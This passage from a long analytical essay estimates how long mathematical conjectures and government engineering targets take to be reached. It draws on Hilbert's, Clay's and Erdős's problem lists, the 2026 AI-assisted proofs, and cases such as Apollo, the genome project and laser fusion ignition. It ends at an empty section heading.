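The larger disagreement is between Laplace's rule and the constant rate. *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (Lipton, 2019), a blog post written with Ken Regan, arrives at Laplace's rule through the "Doomsday argument", which says that if you come across something at a random moment of its life, you are unlikely to have caught it very near its beginning or its end. A conjecture open for t years then has a 75 percent chance of lasting at least another t/3. The time-invariant rule gives the same figure, since T/(T + T/3) is 0.75. For a conjecture open for 87 years, the constant rate gives almost the same chance of lasting another 29, but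 the two methods differ more for older conjectures. A 200-year-old conjecture has a 67 percent chance of lasting another century by the Doomsday argument and a 37 percent chance at the constant rate of 1 percent a year.

Neither approach works for conjectures of all ages. The time-invariant rule gives a year-old conjecture an even chance of being resolved within the next year, which is implausible for the sort of problem listed on Wikipedia. Lipton heard about P versus NP within months of Cook's paper, and notes that the argument would have been wrong by an enormous margin if applied then. Sevilla and Erdil likewise warn that their formula is a poor guide when the record is much shorter than the forecast period, or when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

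A constant rate does not fit the oldest conjectures. The honeycomb conjecture, which says that hexagons divide a surface into equal areas with the least total boundary, appears in a text from 36 BCE, and Thomas Hales proved it in 1999. If 1 percent of open conjectures were solved each year, the chance of one staying open that long would be about one in 700 million. Some conjectures are probably much harder than others, so the rate falls with age as the easy ones are solved, and the centuries when few people did mathematics probably should not count for much.

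For P versus NP in 2012, the time-invariant rule gives a 12/53 chance, or 23 percent, of a solution by 2024, twice the chance the constant rate gives. Judging which estimate was more accurate requires a large set of conjectures, fixed in advance, because one problem that stayed open is not enough evidence.

### Sempere's test

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, set up such a test in November 2022. *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs* describes a list of 206 open conjectures, with the year each was first posed, and forecasts how many will be resolved. The list comes from *Math conjectures and their probabilities of survival* (Sempere, 2022), a dataset extracted from the 1 November 2022 version of Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems. Sempere left out conjectures without a substantial Wikipedia entry, because it would be hard to trace when they were posed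 and whether they were later resolved. The dataset also omits many conjectures about prime numbers and includes only the oldest version of equivalent conjectures.

An important advantage over the earlier studies is that Sempere fixed the list before anyone knew which conjectures would be settled, so no conjecture can have made the list because its proof made it famous. Old conjectures that were settled and then forgotten can't distort the result either, since the test covers only what happens from 2022 onwards.

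Sempere applied Laplace's rule with yearly trials, a choice that makes little difference here because most of the conjectures are decades old. The rule predicts, with 90 percent confidence, that 6 to 16 of the 206 conjectures will be solved within three years. The average of the simulated outcomes is 10.7, recorded as a check in Sempere's code, *Calculating the Laplace probability for unsolved mathematical conjectures*. That is about 1.8 percent a year, well above both constant rates, so the conjectures can serve as a test of all three estimates against each other. The table gives the expected number of solutions, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

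| Period from late 2022 | Laplace's rule | 1% a year | 0.59% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years, to late 2025 | 10.7 (6–16) | 6.1 (2–10) | 3.6 (1–7) |
| 5 years, to late 2027 | 17.2 (11–24) | 10.0 (5–15) | 6.0 (2–10) |
| 10 years, to late 2032 | 31.2 (23–40) | 19.6 (13–27) | 11.8 (7–18) |

Sempere promised to count the solutions after three, five and ten years, and to become more sceptical of the rule if the number fell outside a 99 percent interval. The three-year period ended in late 2025. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a score.

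The number of conjectures solved after three years may not distinguish the three estimates, because their ranges overlap so much. Six or seven solutions would be consistent with all three. Eleven or more would favour Laplace's rule, and three or fewer would count against it. The ten-year count should distinguish Laplace's rule from the 0.59 percent rate almost completely.

The ranges are also too narrow. The code uses a separate random draw for each conjecture, but a new technique can solve several related conjectures at once. The clearest example is AI. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of papers that rely on AI, counted 717 named open problems on which mathematicians have used it. If the count for late 2027 is far above 24, Laplace's rule will have failed, but the reason might be that the way conjectures get solved changed halfway through the test.

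Sempere suggested getting an answer sooner by applying the rule to Wikipedia's list as it stood in 2015 and checking which conjectures mathematicians had solved by 2022. That period ended before AI systems were solving many open problems, so the test would measure the rule under the conditions that produced the older data. Sempere didn't run the test because finding out what had happened to each conjecture would have taken a lot of time, and nobody else appears to have run it.

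## The problem lists of Hilbert, Erdős and the Clay Institute

Sempere's list of conjectures is a good test because Sempere fixed it before anyone knew which ones would be solved, but it is only four years old. Two much older lists were also fixed in advance. The German mathematician David Hilbert posed 23 problems in 1900, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, named seven in 2000 with a prize of $1 million for each. The wait for a solution also starts on the same date for every problem on such a list, so the survival curve is the share still unsolved at each later date.

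Lists of problems compiled afterwards tend to leave out those that were solved quickly. Hilbert's third problem asked, roughly, whether any two flat-sided solids of equal volume can be cut into matching pieces. Hilbert's student Max Dehn showed within months that some cannot. If the question had not been on Hilbert's list, few people would remember it, and a Wikipedia editor collecting famous conjectures would probably have missed it.

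A fixed list can still be a biased sample. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose classic questions that "have resisted solution over the years" (*Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, 2018). Problems chosen this way should take longer to solve than mathematical problems in general.

### Hilbert's 23 problems

Hilbert's solved problems are hard to count because several of the 23 are research programmes and others have only partial answers. The table gives a strict count of the problems that mathematicians generally agree are solved, and a generous count that adds the disputed cases. The last column shows how many of the 23 we would expect to be solved at 0.59 percent a year, the rate Bergal fitted to conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia.

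| Years after 1900 | Strict count | Generous count | Expected at 0.59% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 3 | 7 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 9 | 16 | 10.3 |
| 126 | 9 | 17 | 12.1 |

The strict count consists of problems 3 (solved in 1900), 17 (1927), 7 (1934), 19 (1957), 14 (1959), 10 (1970), 21 (1989), 18 (1998) and 20. Results on problem 20, which concerns equations with conditions fixed at a boundary, accumulated through the century, so it has no single finish date and the table lists it as solved between 1950 and 2000.

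Eight problems are in dispute:

- Problem 1, the continuum hypothesis, asks whether any infinite set is larger than the whole numbers but smaller than the real numbers. By 1963 Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen had shown that the usual axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute it. Some mathematicians regard that as the answer, and others want new axioms that would decide the question.
- Problem 2 asks for a proof that arithmetic contains no contradictions. Gödel showed in 1931 that arithmetic cannot prove this about itself, and Gerhard Gentzen gave a proof in 1936 that relies on a stronger principle.
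- Problems 9 (1927), 11 (1924) and 22 (1907) have solutions that cover the main case but not everything Hilbert's wording could include.
- Problem 5 (1952) depends on how one reads the question.
- Problem 15 asks for firm foundations for a nineteenth-century method of counting geometric figures, and mathematicians supplied them gradually.
- Problem 8 contains the Riemann hypothesis, which was proved in November 2026, but also two other questions about prime numbers. One is whether there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs such as 11 and 13), which was still open in the summer of 2026, according to Trefethen, in *Reflections on the Millennium Problems*.

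The other six Hilbert problems are in neither count. Problems 4 and 23 are too vague to be definitively solved, problem 6 asks for axioms for physics, and problems 12, 13 and 16 are at least partly open.

A constant rate of 0.59 percent fits this record fairly well. The expected number lies between the two counts at 50, 100 and 126 years, and just above the generous count at 25 years. But the two counts differ by a factor of nearly two after a century, so the true rate could be twice as high or somewhat lower.

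The date a problem is considered solved can change, as it did for Problem 21, which concerns differential equations with prescribed behaviour around certain points. Josip Plemelj published a solution in 1908, and mathematicians accepted it for decades. In 1989 Andrei Bolibrukh found a counterexample, which reversed the accepted answer. A dataset compiled in 1925 would therefore have listed a wait of eight years instead of 89.

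Hilbert was no better than anyone else at judging which problems would be solved first. According to a story told by the mathematician Carl Ludwig Siegel, Hilbert said in a lecture around 1920 that he might live to see the Riemann hypothesis proved, and that the youngest people in the room might see Fermat's Last Theorem proved. He thought nobody present would live to see a proof that 2 raised to the power √2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. The three were proved in the opposite order, with the transcendence proof coming about a decade later, Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s and the Riemann hypothesis in 2026.

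### The Clay Institute's seven

The institute announced its problems in Paris on 24 May 2000. The table gives their status in early December 2026.

| Problem | Status | Date of proof | Years from May 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poincaré conjecture | proved | 2002–2003 | about 3 |
| Navier–Stokes equations | solved, with an outside force | 8 September 2026 | 26.3 |
| Navier–Stokes equations | solved, with no outside force | 20 November 2026 | 26.5 |
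| Riemann hypothesis | proved | 20 November 2026 | 26.5 |
| Yang–Mills theory and the mass gap | half proved | 26 October 2026 (that half) | open |
| P versus NP | open | – | open |
| Hodge conjecture | open | – | open |
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | open | – | open |

The Poincaré conjecture, posed in 1904, is that if every loop in a closed three-dimensional space can shrink to a point, the space has the form of a three-dimensional sphere. Grigori Perelman put a proof online in 2002 and 2003.

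The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. The Clay Institute asked whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite at some point. Under the official terms, a proof that flows stay smooth may assume that no outside force acts on the fluid, but a proof of breakdown may add a smooth force. OpenAI's proof, which *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?* (Freiberger, 2026) dates to 8 September, uses such a force, so it met the written terms.

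The more natural question is whether a breakdown can happen without any force. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic answered it on 20 November with heavy use of AI. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, noted on his blog that month that their proof has a version a computer can check. For this problem, the choice of finish date makes a difference of only ten weeks.

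Elapsed time is a poor measure of the work involved. About 10,000 AI agents worked on OpenAI's solution for 88 hours, equivalent to one agent working nonstop for a century, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). The computing and electricity cost an estimated $10 million or more, ten times the prize, which OpenAI has said it will not seek. According to the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), the solution also follows a strategy close to one that Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had suggested, which built on decades of earlier work.

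To solve Clay's Yang–Mills problem, one must prove both that the quantum theory behind the strong nuclear force makes mathematical sense in four dimensions and that its particles have a minimum mass above zero (the "mass gap"). OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of the first part in October 2026. A committee of five outside experts accepted it the next month in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). The mass gap was still open in late November. A dataset should count Yang–Mills as open because Clay's terms require both parts, though a dataset that split the problem in two would gain a solved case.

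OpenAI may also have worked on another of the seven. In September 2026, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem* that the company was near a further solution. The article's tags name the Hodge conjecture, which concerns the shapes that polynomial equations describe. No solution seems to have followed by early December. Claims of being "close" are hard to interpret even when they come from people who have just solved a problem of the same standing.

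### The Riemann hypothesis and its three start dates

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann suggested that all the relevant zeros of the zeta function, meaning the points where it equals zero, lie on one line. This is the Riemann hypothesis, and it matters because those zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Hilbert included the question in his list in 1900, and Clay did so in 2000. By November 2026 it had been open for 167 years since Riemann suggested it, 126 years since Hilbert's list and 26 years since Clay's.

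The right start date for the Riemann hypothesis depends on the question. The 1859 date suits estimates of how long conjectures last, the Hilbert date suits comparisons with the other 22 problems on his list, and the Clay date suits studies of what happened after a sponsor offered $1 million. Using all three in one dataset would be a mistake because a single proof would count as three solutions.

The problem also changed while it was unsolved. In 1859 much of its interest lay in how far the count of primes could stray from a simple formula. Trefethen points out that computers have since checked more than twelve trillion zeros and found every one on the line. A later zero off the line would have changed the count of primes too little for current computers to detect. By 2026 mathematicians cared more about the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a wider family of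 functions and has many more consequences. The November 2026 proof covers the generalised hypothesis for one large class of these functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

Alpöge found the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis with Anthropic's AI model Claude and released it in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check step by step. It ran to 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein compiled all of it on his university's servers, checked that it used only Lean's three standard axioms, and ran it through a second, independently written checking program (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Everything passed on 21 November, a day after the announcement. Four days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

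Human understanding is developing much more slowly. Rubinstein's guide to the proof for the original hypothesis, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It still relied on thirteen intermediate statements that it did not fully prove.

### Clay's delay between proof and prize

Mathematicians used to be able to confirm a proof only by working through it, so they came to understand it at about the same time as they established that it was correct. After Perelman's papers on the Poincaré conjecture, other mathematicians spent years writing out the details. Clay awarded him the prize, which he declined, on 18 March 2010, more than seven years after the first paper appeared. A dataset that counted the award as the solution date would give the conjecture a wait of almost ten years instead of about three.

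The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* set three conditions before it will consider a solution:

- A qualifying outlet must have published it.
- At least two years must have passed since publication.
- Mathematicians around the world must generally accept it.

The Clay Mathematics Institute therefore cannot award a prize for the 2026 proofs before late 2028, and it is unsettled whether it will award one at all. Its president, Martin Bridson, said of the Riemann prize, "We haven't decided," and noted that the rules come from a pre-AI era (Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*). The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) recognises that formal checking was much less developed when the rules were written, but defends the "unhurried nature" of the process. The institute wants both a correct answer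 and broad acceptance that comes from understanding.

That policy is reasonable for a prize, but it makes the Clay Institute's list a poor measure of how long problems take to be solved. According to a Japanese explainer, 科学なるほど新聞's *ミレニアム懸賞問題* (2026), the institute's web page still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 21 November 2026. The institute had moved Navier–Stokes to a separate category called "Active". The page therefore showed one of the seven problems as solved that day, whereas a count of proofs gives three.

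### Testing a constant rate against 2026

At Bergal's rate of 0.59 percent a year, the chance that a given problem is solved within 26.5 years is 1 − exp(−0.0059 × 26.5), or 14.5 percent. We would therefore expect about one of the seven Clay problems to have been solved by August 2026, and one had been.

By the end of November there were three. If the problems are independent, the chance of three or more in 26.5 years is about 7 percent. That is mildly surprising, but it would not convince many statisticians that the rate is wrong. With Hisano and Sornette's rate of 1 percent, the expected number is 1.6, and the chance of three or more rises to about 21 percent, which isn't surprising.

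The timing looks like much stronger evidence against a constant rate of 0.59 percent a year. Six problems were open at the start of September 2026, and people and AI systems solved two of them within three months. At that rate, each problem has about a 0.15 percent chance of being solved in a given quarter. Six problems form 15 pairs, so the chance of two solutions in that quarter is about 15 × 0.0015², or 1 in 30,000.

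This number is misleading, because nobody picked those three months in advance. We picked them because they contained two solutions. There have been more than a hundred quarters since May 2000, and a pair of solutions in any of them would have caught our attention. A fairer question is how likely it was that some two of the seven would fall within three months of each other at any time since the announcement. For two particular problems, with rate r, window w and total period T, that chance is approximately

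w × r × (1 − exp(−2rT))

which is 0.04 percent here. Seven problems make 21 pairs, so the total is about 0.8 percent, or 1 in 120.

The length of the window is also a choice. If we date Navier–Stokes by the proof without an external force, it was solved on the same day as the Riemann hypothesis. The chance of both being solved on a day named in advance is about 1 in 250 million, but treating the evidence as thousands of times stronger because of that coincidence would be absurd.

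| Event, at a constant 0.59% a year | Chance |
|---|---|
| Two of six solved in one particular day | 1 in 250 million |
| Two of six solved in one particular three-month period | 1 in 30,000 |
| Some two of seven solved within three months of each other since 2000 | 1 in 120 |
| Some two of seven solved within a year of each other since 2000 | 1 in 30 |
| Three or more of seven solved since 2000 | 1 in 15 |

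After these corrections, the chance of such a result under a constant rate is between 1 in 15 and 1 in 120. That is decent evidence against one, though much weaker than 1 in 30,000 would be.

The case for a change in the rate rests more on how people found the proofs. AI did a large part of the work on both, and the same tools were solving many other problems that year. The calculation also assumes that solutions are independent, which was clearly false here, since Alpöge took part in both of the proofs announced on 20 November. As with Sempere's forecasts, solutions that share a method tend to arrive together.

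We can estimate the new rate roughly if we assume it began in January 2026, when AI systems started to solve problems that had no known answer. From then until early December, Clay's open problems spent a combined total of about 5.3 years unsolved, and two were solved. That gives a rate of about 0.4 solutions a year per problem, with a 95 percent range from 0.05 to 1.4. The range is too wide to give much idea of when the remaining four will be solved, but even its lower end is about eight times Bergal's rate. The rate may also drop again, because the companies probably started with the problems that looked most tractable.

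Trefethen finished his essay shortly before September 2026 and expected to live to see at least one of Riemann, Navier–Stokes and P versus NP resolved. He speculated that questions which stay open for a century despite intense effort may be "so smooth" that they offer nothing to grab hold of. If so, the oldest problems should have a very low yearly solution rate. The two older problems have since been resolved, while P versus NP is still open. These are only three cases, but they count against the idea that great age makes a problem nearly hopeless, at least for the methods of 2026.

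The announcement also surprised forecasters. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that a week earlier they still expected the problem to remain open until 2035. Even that date, nine years away, was far more optimistic than a base rate with a half-life of about a century. Yudkowsky also argues that after AI's earlier successes it was fair to ask whether it was solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it, but that this is a harder explanation to apply to the Riemann hypothesis, since people had been naming it as a test for decades.

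The test above leaves out some spectacular results for the same reason. On 4 December 2026 OpenAI released two proofs that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false. The conjecture held that any space with the basic form of a four-dimensional sphere also matches it under the stricter rules of calculus. Kim Morrison, who helped develop the programme behind one of the proofs, reports in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) that the other has a Lean version. Lean accepted its central theorem, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). But the conjecture is on neither Hilbert's list nor Clay's, and adding it now because it has been solved would bring back the bias that a fixed list avoids.

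### Erdős's problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, often with prizes from $10 to several thousand dollars. They would make a far larger sample than Hilbert's 23 problems or the Clay Institute's seven, but nobody compiled them into one list at the time. Thomas Bloom, an English mathematician, started collecting them on a website in early 2023 with a couple of hundred problems, and had nearly 1,000 by August 2025. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) gives 565 solved and 652 open at the start of August 2026.

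Bloom's list of Erdős problems has some of the advantages of a fixed list, because a problem qualifies if Erdős posed it, whether or not anyone has solved it. But Bloom chose which problems to add and when, and had to decide what the vaguer ones meant. Erdős posed the problems over several decades, and every open one is at least about 30 years old.

Of Erdős's problems, 54 percent are still open. If a typical problem on the list is 50 years old, which is a guess, a constant solution rate of about 1.2 percent a year would leave that share unsolved. This crude estimate is close to Hisano and Sornette's figure for famous conjectures. One would expect Erdős's problems to be solved faster because they include many minor questions, but minor questions also get less attention.

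The recent pace looks much faster. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, before AI systems could contribute much, 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" on the website. That is nearly 7 percent a year, even as a share of all the roughly 1,000 problems Bloom had collected by the end of that period. However, some of those changes only recorded a proof found years before. The website probably also sped things up by showing people which problems were open and giving them a place to discuss them.

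Quanta Magazine gives no total comparable to the 111 for the later months, so there is no clean count of solutions before and after AI arrived in late 2025. The closest substitute comes from Google DeepMind, which made two systematic attempts and recorded how many problems it tried.

| Attempt | Open problems tried | New solutions | Solutions found in old papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 700 | 4 | 9 |
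| May 2026 | 353 | 9 | none reported |

Nine of the 13 "open" problems that the team settled in the first attempt had already been solved. The share of problems with a new solution then rose from 0.6 percent to 2.5 percent in about four months. Part of that rise may come from the choice of problems, since the May attempt covered only problems already written in formal logic. The May attempt cost a few hundred dollars per problem tried.

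Hobbyists have also overlooked solutions in old papers. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, a student at Cambridge, posted a proof of problem 333 that Barreto and a friend, Liam Price, had obtained from an AI model. They believed it was the first Erdős problem that AI had solved on its own. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. A dataset built from the website that morning would have overstated the problem's waiting time by 48 years.

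On 4 January 2026 the pair had a solution to problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others, and this time nobody found an earlier one. They had noticed that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 made little progress when told a problem was unsolved, so they wrote prompts that made the problem seem easier than it was. Price also had a fresh copy of the model check each solution, and repeated this until one passed.

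### Which problems fell first

AI's early successes were mostly in number theory, combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things) and graph theory, which studies networks. Erdős worked mainly in these fields, and large language models have done better in them than in most others. The first problems AI solved were also fairly obscure. Tao described the systems as good at searching big lists for "low-hanging fruit" and warned that many failures go unreported, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*.

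The results of 2025 had been modest. By late May, Tao and three colleagues had tried AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that writes and improves computer programs, on 67 problems. It beat the best known result on 23 of them by a small margin, equalled it on 36 and fell short on eight. Most of the gains were better numerical values on problems with no defined endpoint, so they would not count as solutions here.

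In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, a mathematician then at the University of California, Los Angeles, used ChatGPT to settle whether a popular method for finding the lowest point of a function always reaches it, a question Yurii Nesterov had raised 42 years earlier, in 1983. Ryu solved a simplified version in about 12 hours over three days, and the full version took a few more days. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs that contained useful steps, and Ryu picked out the correct parts and fed them back.

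Some advances have no waiting time because nobody had posed the problem. For example, mathematicians using AlphaEvolve to search for certain complicated ways of shuffling cards found a hidden structure of high-dimensional cubes. A dataset of announced challenges will always miss such discoveries.

In February 2026, First Proof set ten research-level questions that were unlikely to be in any model's training data and gave entrants a week to solve them. The AI systems solved more than half. Because First Proof named the questions beforehand, the failures are on record too, which makes the test in some ways more informative than a long list of successes.

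Solutions to the more important Erdős problems soon followed. In May a paper by Barreto, Price, Tao and others resolved problem 1196, about sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. On 20 May OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture of 1946, about how many pairs of points in a set in the plane can be the same distance apart. The conjecture had stood for 80 years, and mathematicians had generally believed it. The proof used algebraic number theory, which nobody had successfully applied to the question before. On 1 August the company announced ten more advances by an unreleased model, three of them solutions to Erdős problems.

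A single idea can then settle other problems. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of Erdős's sum-product conjecture for real numbers. The conjecture says that a set of numbers must produce many different sums or many different products. The version for whole numbers is still open, so a careful dataset would record one solved case and one open case, even if a headline reported a single solution.

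The order was roughly what a mix of easy and hard problems would produce, with obscure problems solved first and famous ones later, but the speed was surprising. The unit distance conjecture was resolved only about four and a half months after problem 728, and the Riemann hypothesis six months after that.

AI has also changed who works on the remaining problems. Noga Alon of Princeton, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying: "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore." Tao has stepped back from the website's community as well. If many others do the same, how long the 652 open problems remain unsolved will depend mainly on which ones AI companies and hobbyists try and how much computing they use.

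## Government engineering targets with a date

For a government engineering target with a date, we can measure both how long the government allowed and how long the target took to reach. The table covers seven American targets. Three were reached early, one was reached ten years late, and nobody has reached the other three on their original terms.

| Target | Announced | Promised for | Reached | Waiting time | Public money |
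|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | May 1961 | end of 1969 | July 1969 | 8 years | about $25 billion |
| Human genome sequence | 1990 | end of 2005 | April 2003 | 13 years | $2.7 billion (1991 dollars) |
| Solar power at 6 cents a kilowatt-hour | 2011 | 2020 | September 2017 | 6.5 years | roughly $200–300 million a year |
| Fusion ignition by laser | 1997 | September 2012 | December 2022 | 26 years | $3.5 billion for the laser, over $2 billion for experiments to 2012 |
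| Magnetic fusion demonstration plant | October 1980 | end of 2000 | open | 46 years so far | little of the planned increase |
| 16 billion gallons a year of cellulosic biofuel | December 2007 | 2022 | open | 19 years so far | up to $385 million offered for the first plants |
| Affordable 80-mile-per-gallon family car | September 1993 | 2004 | programme ended in 2002 | over 8 years at the end | $814 million by 2001 |

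### Three targets reached early

On 25 May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. The United States had 15 minutes of experience with human spaceflight. But the physics of the journey had long been understood, and the F-1 engine that would lift the Moon rocket was already in development. Most of the remaining work was building and testing very large machines, which Congress funded. NASA's budget peaked in 1966 at more than 4 percent of federal spending. Apollo cost roughly $100 billion in 1991 dollars, nearly forty times as much as the Human Genome Project.

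Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969, five months before Kennedy's end-of-decade deadline. A draft of Kennedy's speech had named 1967, which would have made the landing two years late, but NASA's leaders asked for a looser date. In January 1967 a fire on the launch pad killed three astronauts and delayed the first crewed Apollo flight until October 1968.

The Human Genome Project set out in 1990 to read the roughly 3 billion letters of human DNA. Officials had told Congress that it would take until the end of 2005 and cost about $3 billion in 1991 dollars. *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), the announcement by NHGRI, the US genome institute that led the work, gives a completion date of 14 April 2003 and a cost of $2.7 billion. The budget allowed about a dollar a letter when sequencing cost several dollars a letter, so the planners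 were counting on the price to fall. By 2002 it was less than ten cents. Celera, a private rival, also pushed the public project to hurry by announcing in 1998 that it would sequence the genome in three years. The public project then moved its deadline forward to 2003.

The Human Genome Project called a sequence "finished" if it had fewer than one error in 10,000 letters and its only gaps were in regions that existing technology could not read reliably, so the project could meet its target without sequencing the hardest stretches of DNA. The 2003 sequence covered about 99 percent of the regions that contain genes but only 92 percent of the genome, according to NHGRI's later fact sheet, *Human Genome Project*. Another consortium filled the remaining gaps in March 2022. The project took 13 years to meet its own standard, and a complete sequence took 32. For a dataset of challenges, 13 is the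 better figure because the project stated its standard before it finished, but it shouldn't be labeled "complete human genome".

The third early success was SunShot, which the Department of Energy launched in 2011 with a target of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, without subsidies, for large solar farms by 2020. The department's *Energy Department Announces Achievement of SunShot Goal* reported in September 2017 that the average price had reached the target, largely because solar hardware had become so much cheaper. The starting price was about 28 cents, according to the department's *New Solar Opportunities for a New Decade*. Getting from 28 to 6 cents in ten years required a fall of about 14 percent a year, and the actual fall was about 20 percent a year.

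The calculation used the climate of Kansas City, Missouri, as a national average, according to Greentech Media's *DOE Officially Marks SunShot’s $1 per Watt Goal for Utility-Scale Solar*, so sunnier places probably reached 6 cents earlier and cloudier ones later. The cost of solar power for homes had also fallen, from 52 cents to 16, but the department was still working towards its 2020 target for homes.

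SunShot was also only partly responsible for the drop in solar prices. Since the 1970s, panel prices had fallen by roughly a fifth with every doubling of total production, and by the 2010s most of that production was in Asia. The department set a goal slightly more ambitious than this trend implied, and prices then began to fall faster.

### Ignition, ten years late

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, does this by firing 192 laser beams into a gold cylinder smaller than a dime. The cylinder's inner wall turns the laser light into X-rays, which heat a peppercorn-sized capsule of hydrogen fuel. The capsule's surface blows off, and the recoil crushes the fuel until it is hotter than the centre of the Sun. The fuel ignites if it then heats itself enough to keep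 burning. The facility's main purpose is to help scientists check nuclear warheads without test explosions.

The idea dates from the 1960s, when the Livermore physicist John Nuckolls estimated that about 1,000 joules of laser energy would be enough. The laboratory's director, Kim Budil, told the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026) that it took 2 million. Construction of the National Ignition Facility began in 1997. It was due to finish in 2002 and cost about $2.1 billion, according to *National Ignition Facility*, a report by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress. It opened in 2009 and cost $3.5 billion.

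The formal campaign to reach ignition started in 2005. That year, a panel of independent scientists judged success by the end of fiscal year 2010 unlikely. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2010) found that the campaign's cost had grown from $1.6 billion to more than $2 billion and that its completion date had slipped to the end of September 2012. That date also passed without ignition. The schedule was based on the assumption that computer simulations predicted the implosions well, but an official admitted in Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility’s failure to achieve ignition* that they did not. Some laser light bounced back out of the cylinder holding the fuel capsule or hit the wrong part of its wall, which could flatten the capsule instead of squeezing it evenly.

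By 2016 the US government had stopped promising a date for ignition at the National Ignition Facility. Its new goal, reported in AIP's *National Ignition Facility May Never Ignite, DOE Admits* (2016), was to determine by 2020 whether the facility could achieve ignition at all. Stephen Bodner, a former head of laser fusion at the US Naval Research Laboratory, had predicted in 1995 that instabilities would prevent ignition there, and he told AIP that the government had now confirmed his prediction. The government did miss its original deadline, but the Livermore team achieved ignition on 5 December 2022, after raising the laser's energy, changing how it fired and improving the capsules. That shot produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light.

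The date of ignition depends on the definition. GAO reported that the campaign defined ignition as fusion energy at least equal to the laser energy. The facility first achieved that in December 2022. Physicists more often mean the point at which the fuel's own heating exceeds all its losses, one of several thresholds known as the Lawson criteria. *Quantum effects in plasmas* (2026) dates that to August 2021, when a shot produced 1.35 megajoules. John Lawson himself had in mind the conditions for a useful reactor, which he put at an energy gain of 2, according to *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2025). The campaign's promise should be judged by its own definition, so ignition came ten years late.

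Progress towards ignition was hard to forecast from earlier results because once the fuel starts to heat itself, slightly better compression releases much more energy. In April 2025 the facility repeated a capsule design that had earlier produced about 5 megajoules. With a higher-quality capsule and better laser delivery, it produced 8.6 megajoules, which is still the record, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026).

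### From ignition to a power plant

The definition of ignition doesn't count the electricity that runs the lasers. AIP's *National Ignition Facility Achieves Long-Sought Fusion Goal* (2022) estimates that each shot draws about 300 megajoules from the grid, so even the record shot returned less than 3 percent of that. The energy came out as heat, and a power station would lose more than half of it in making electricity.

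Part of the problem is the facility's 1980s laser technology, which wastes more than 99 percent of its power. Modern lasers might reach 20 percent efficiency. Riccardo Betti of the University of Rochester says in Physics World's *National Ignition Facility’s ignition milestone sparks fresh push for laser fusion* that even then, a plant would need each capsule to release at least 50 to 100 times the laser energy. At 20 percent efficiency, one unit of electricity gives 0.2 units of laser light. A gain of 50 turns that into 10 units of heat, from which a generator produces about 4 units of electricity. At the record gain of 4.13, the same plant would produce only a third of the electricity its lasers used.

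A laser fusion plant would also have to fire several times a second, or hundreds of thousands of times a day, while the facility fires about once a day. *NIF and JLF User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities* (Evangelista, 2026) reports that a planned upgrade should add 20 percent to the facility's laser energy and perhaps raise the yield to 30 megajoules or more. That would help with the gain but not the firing rate. In 2022 Budil estimated that a laser fusion plant was a few decades away.

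### Fusion power by 2000

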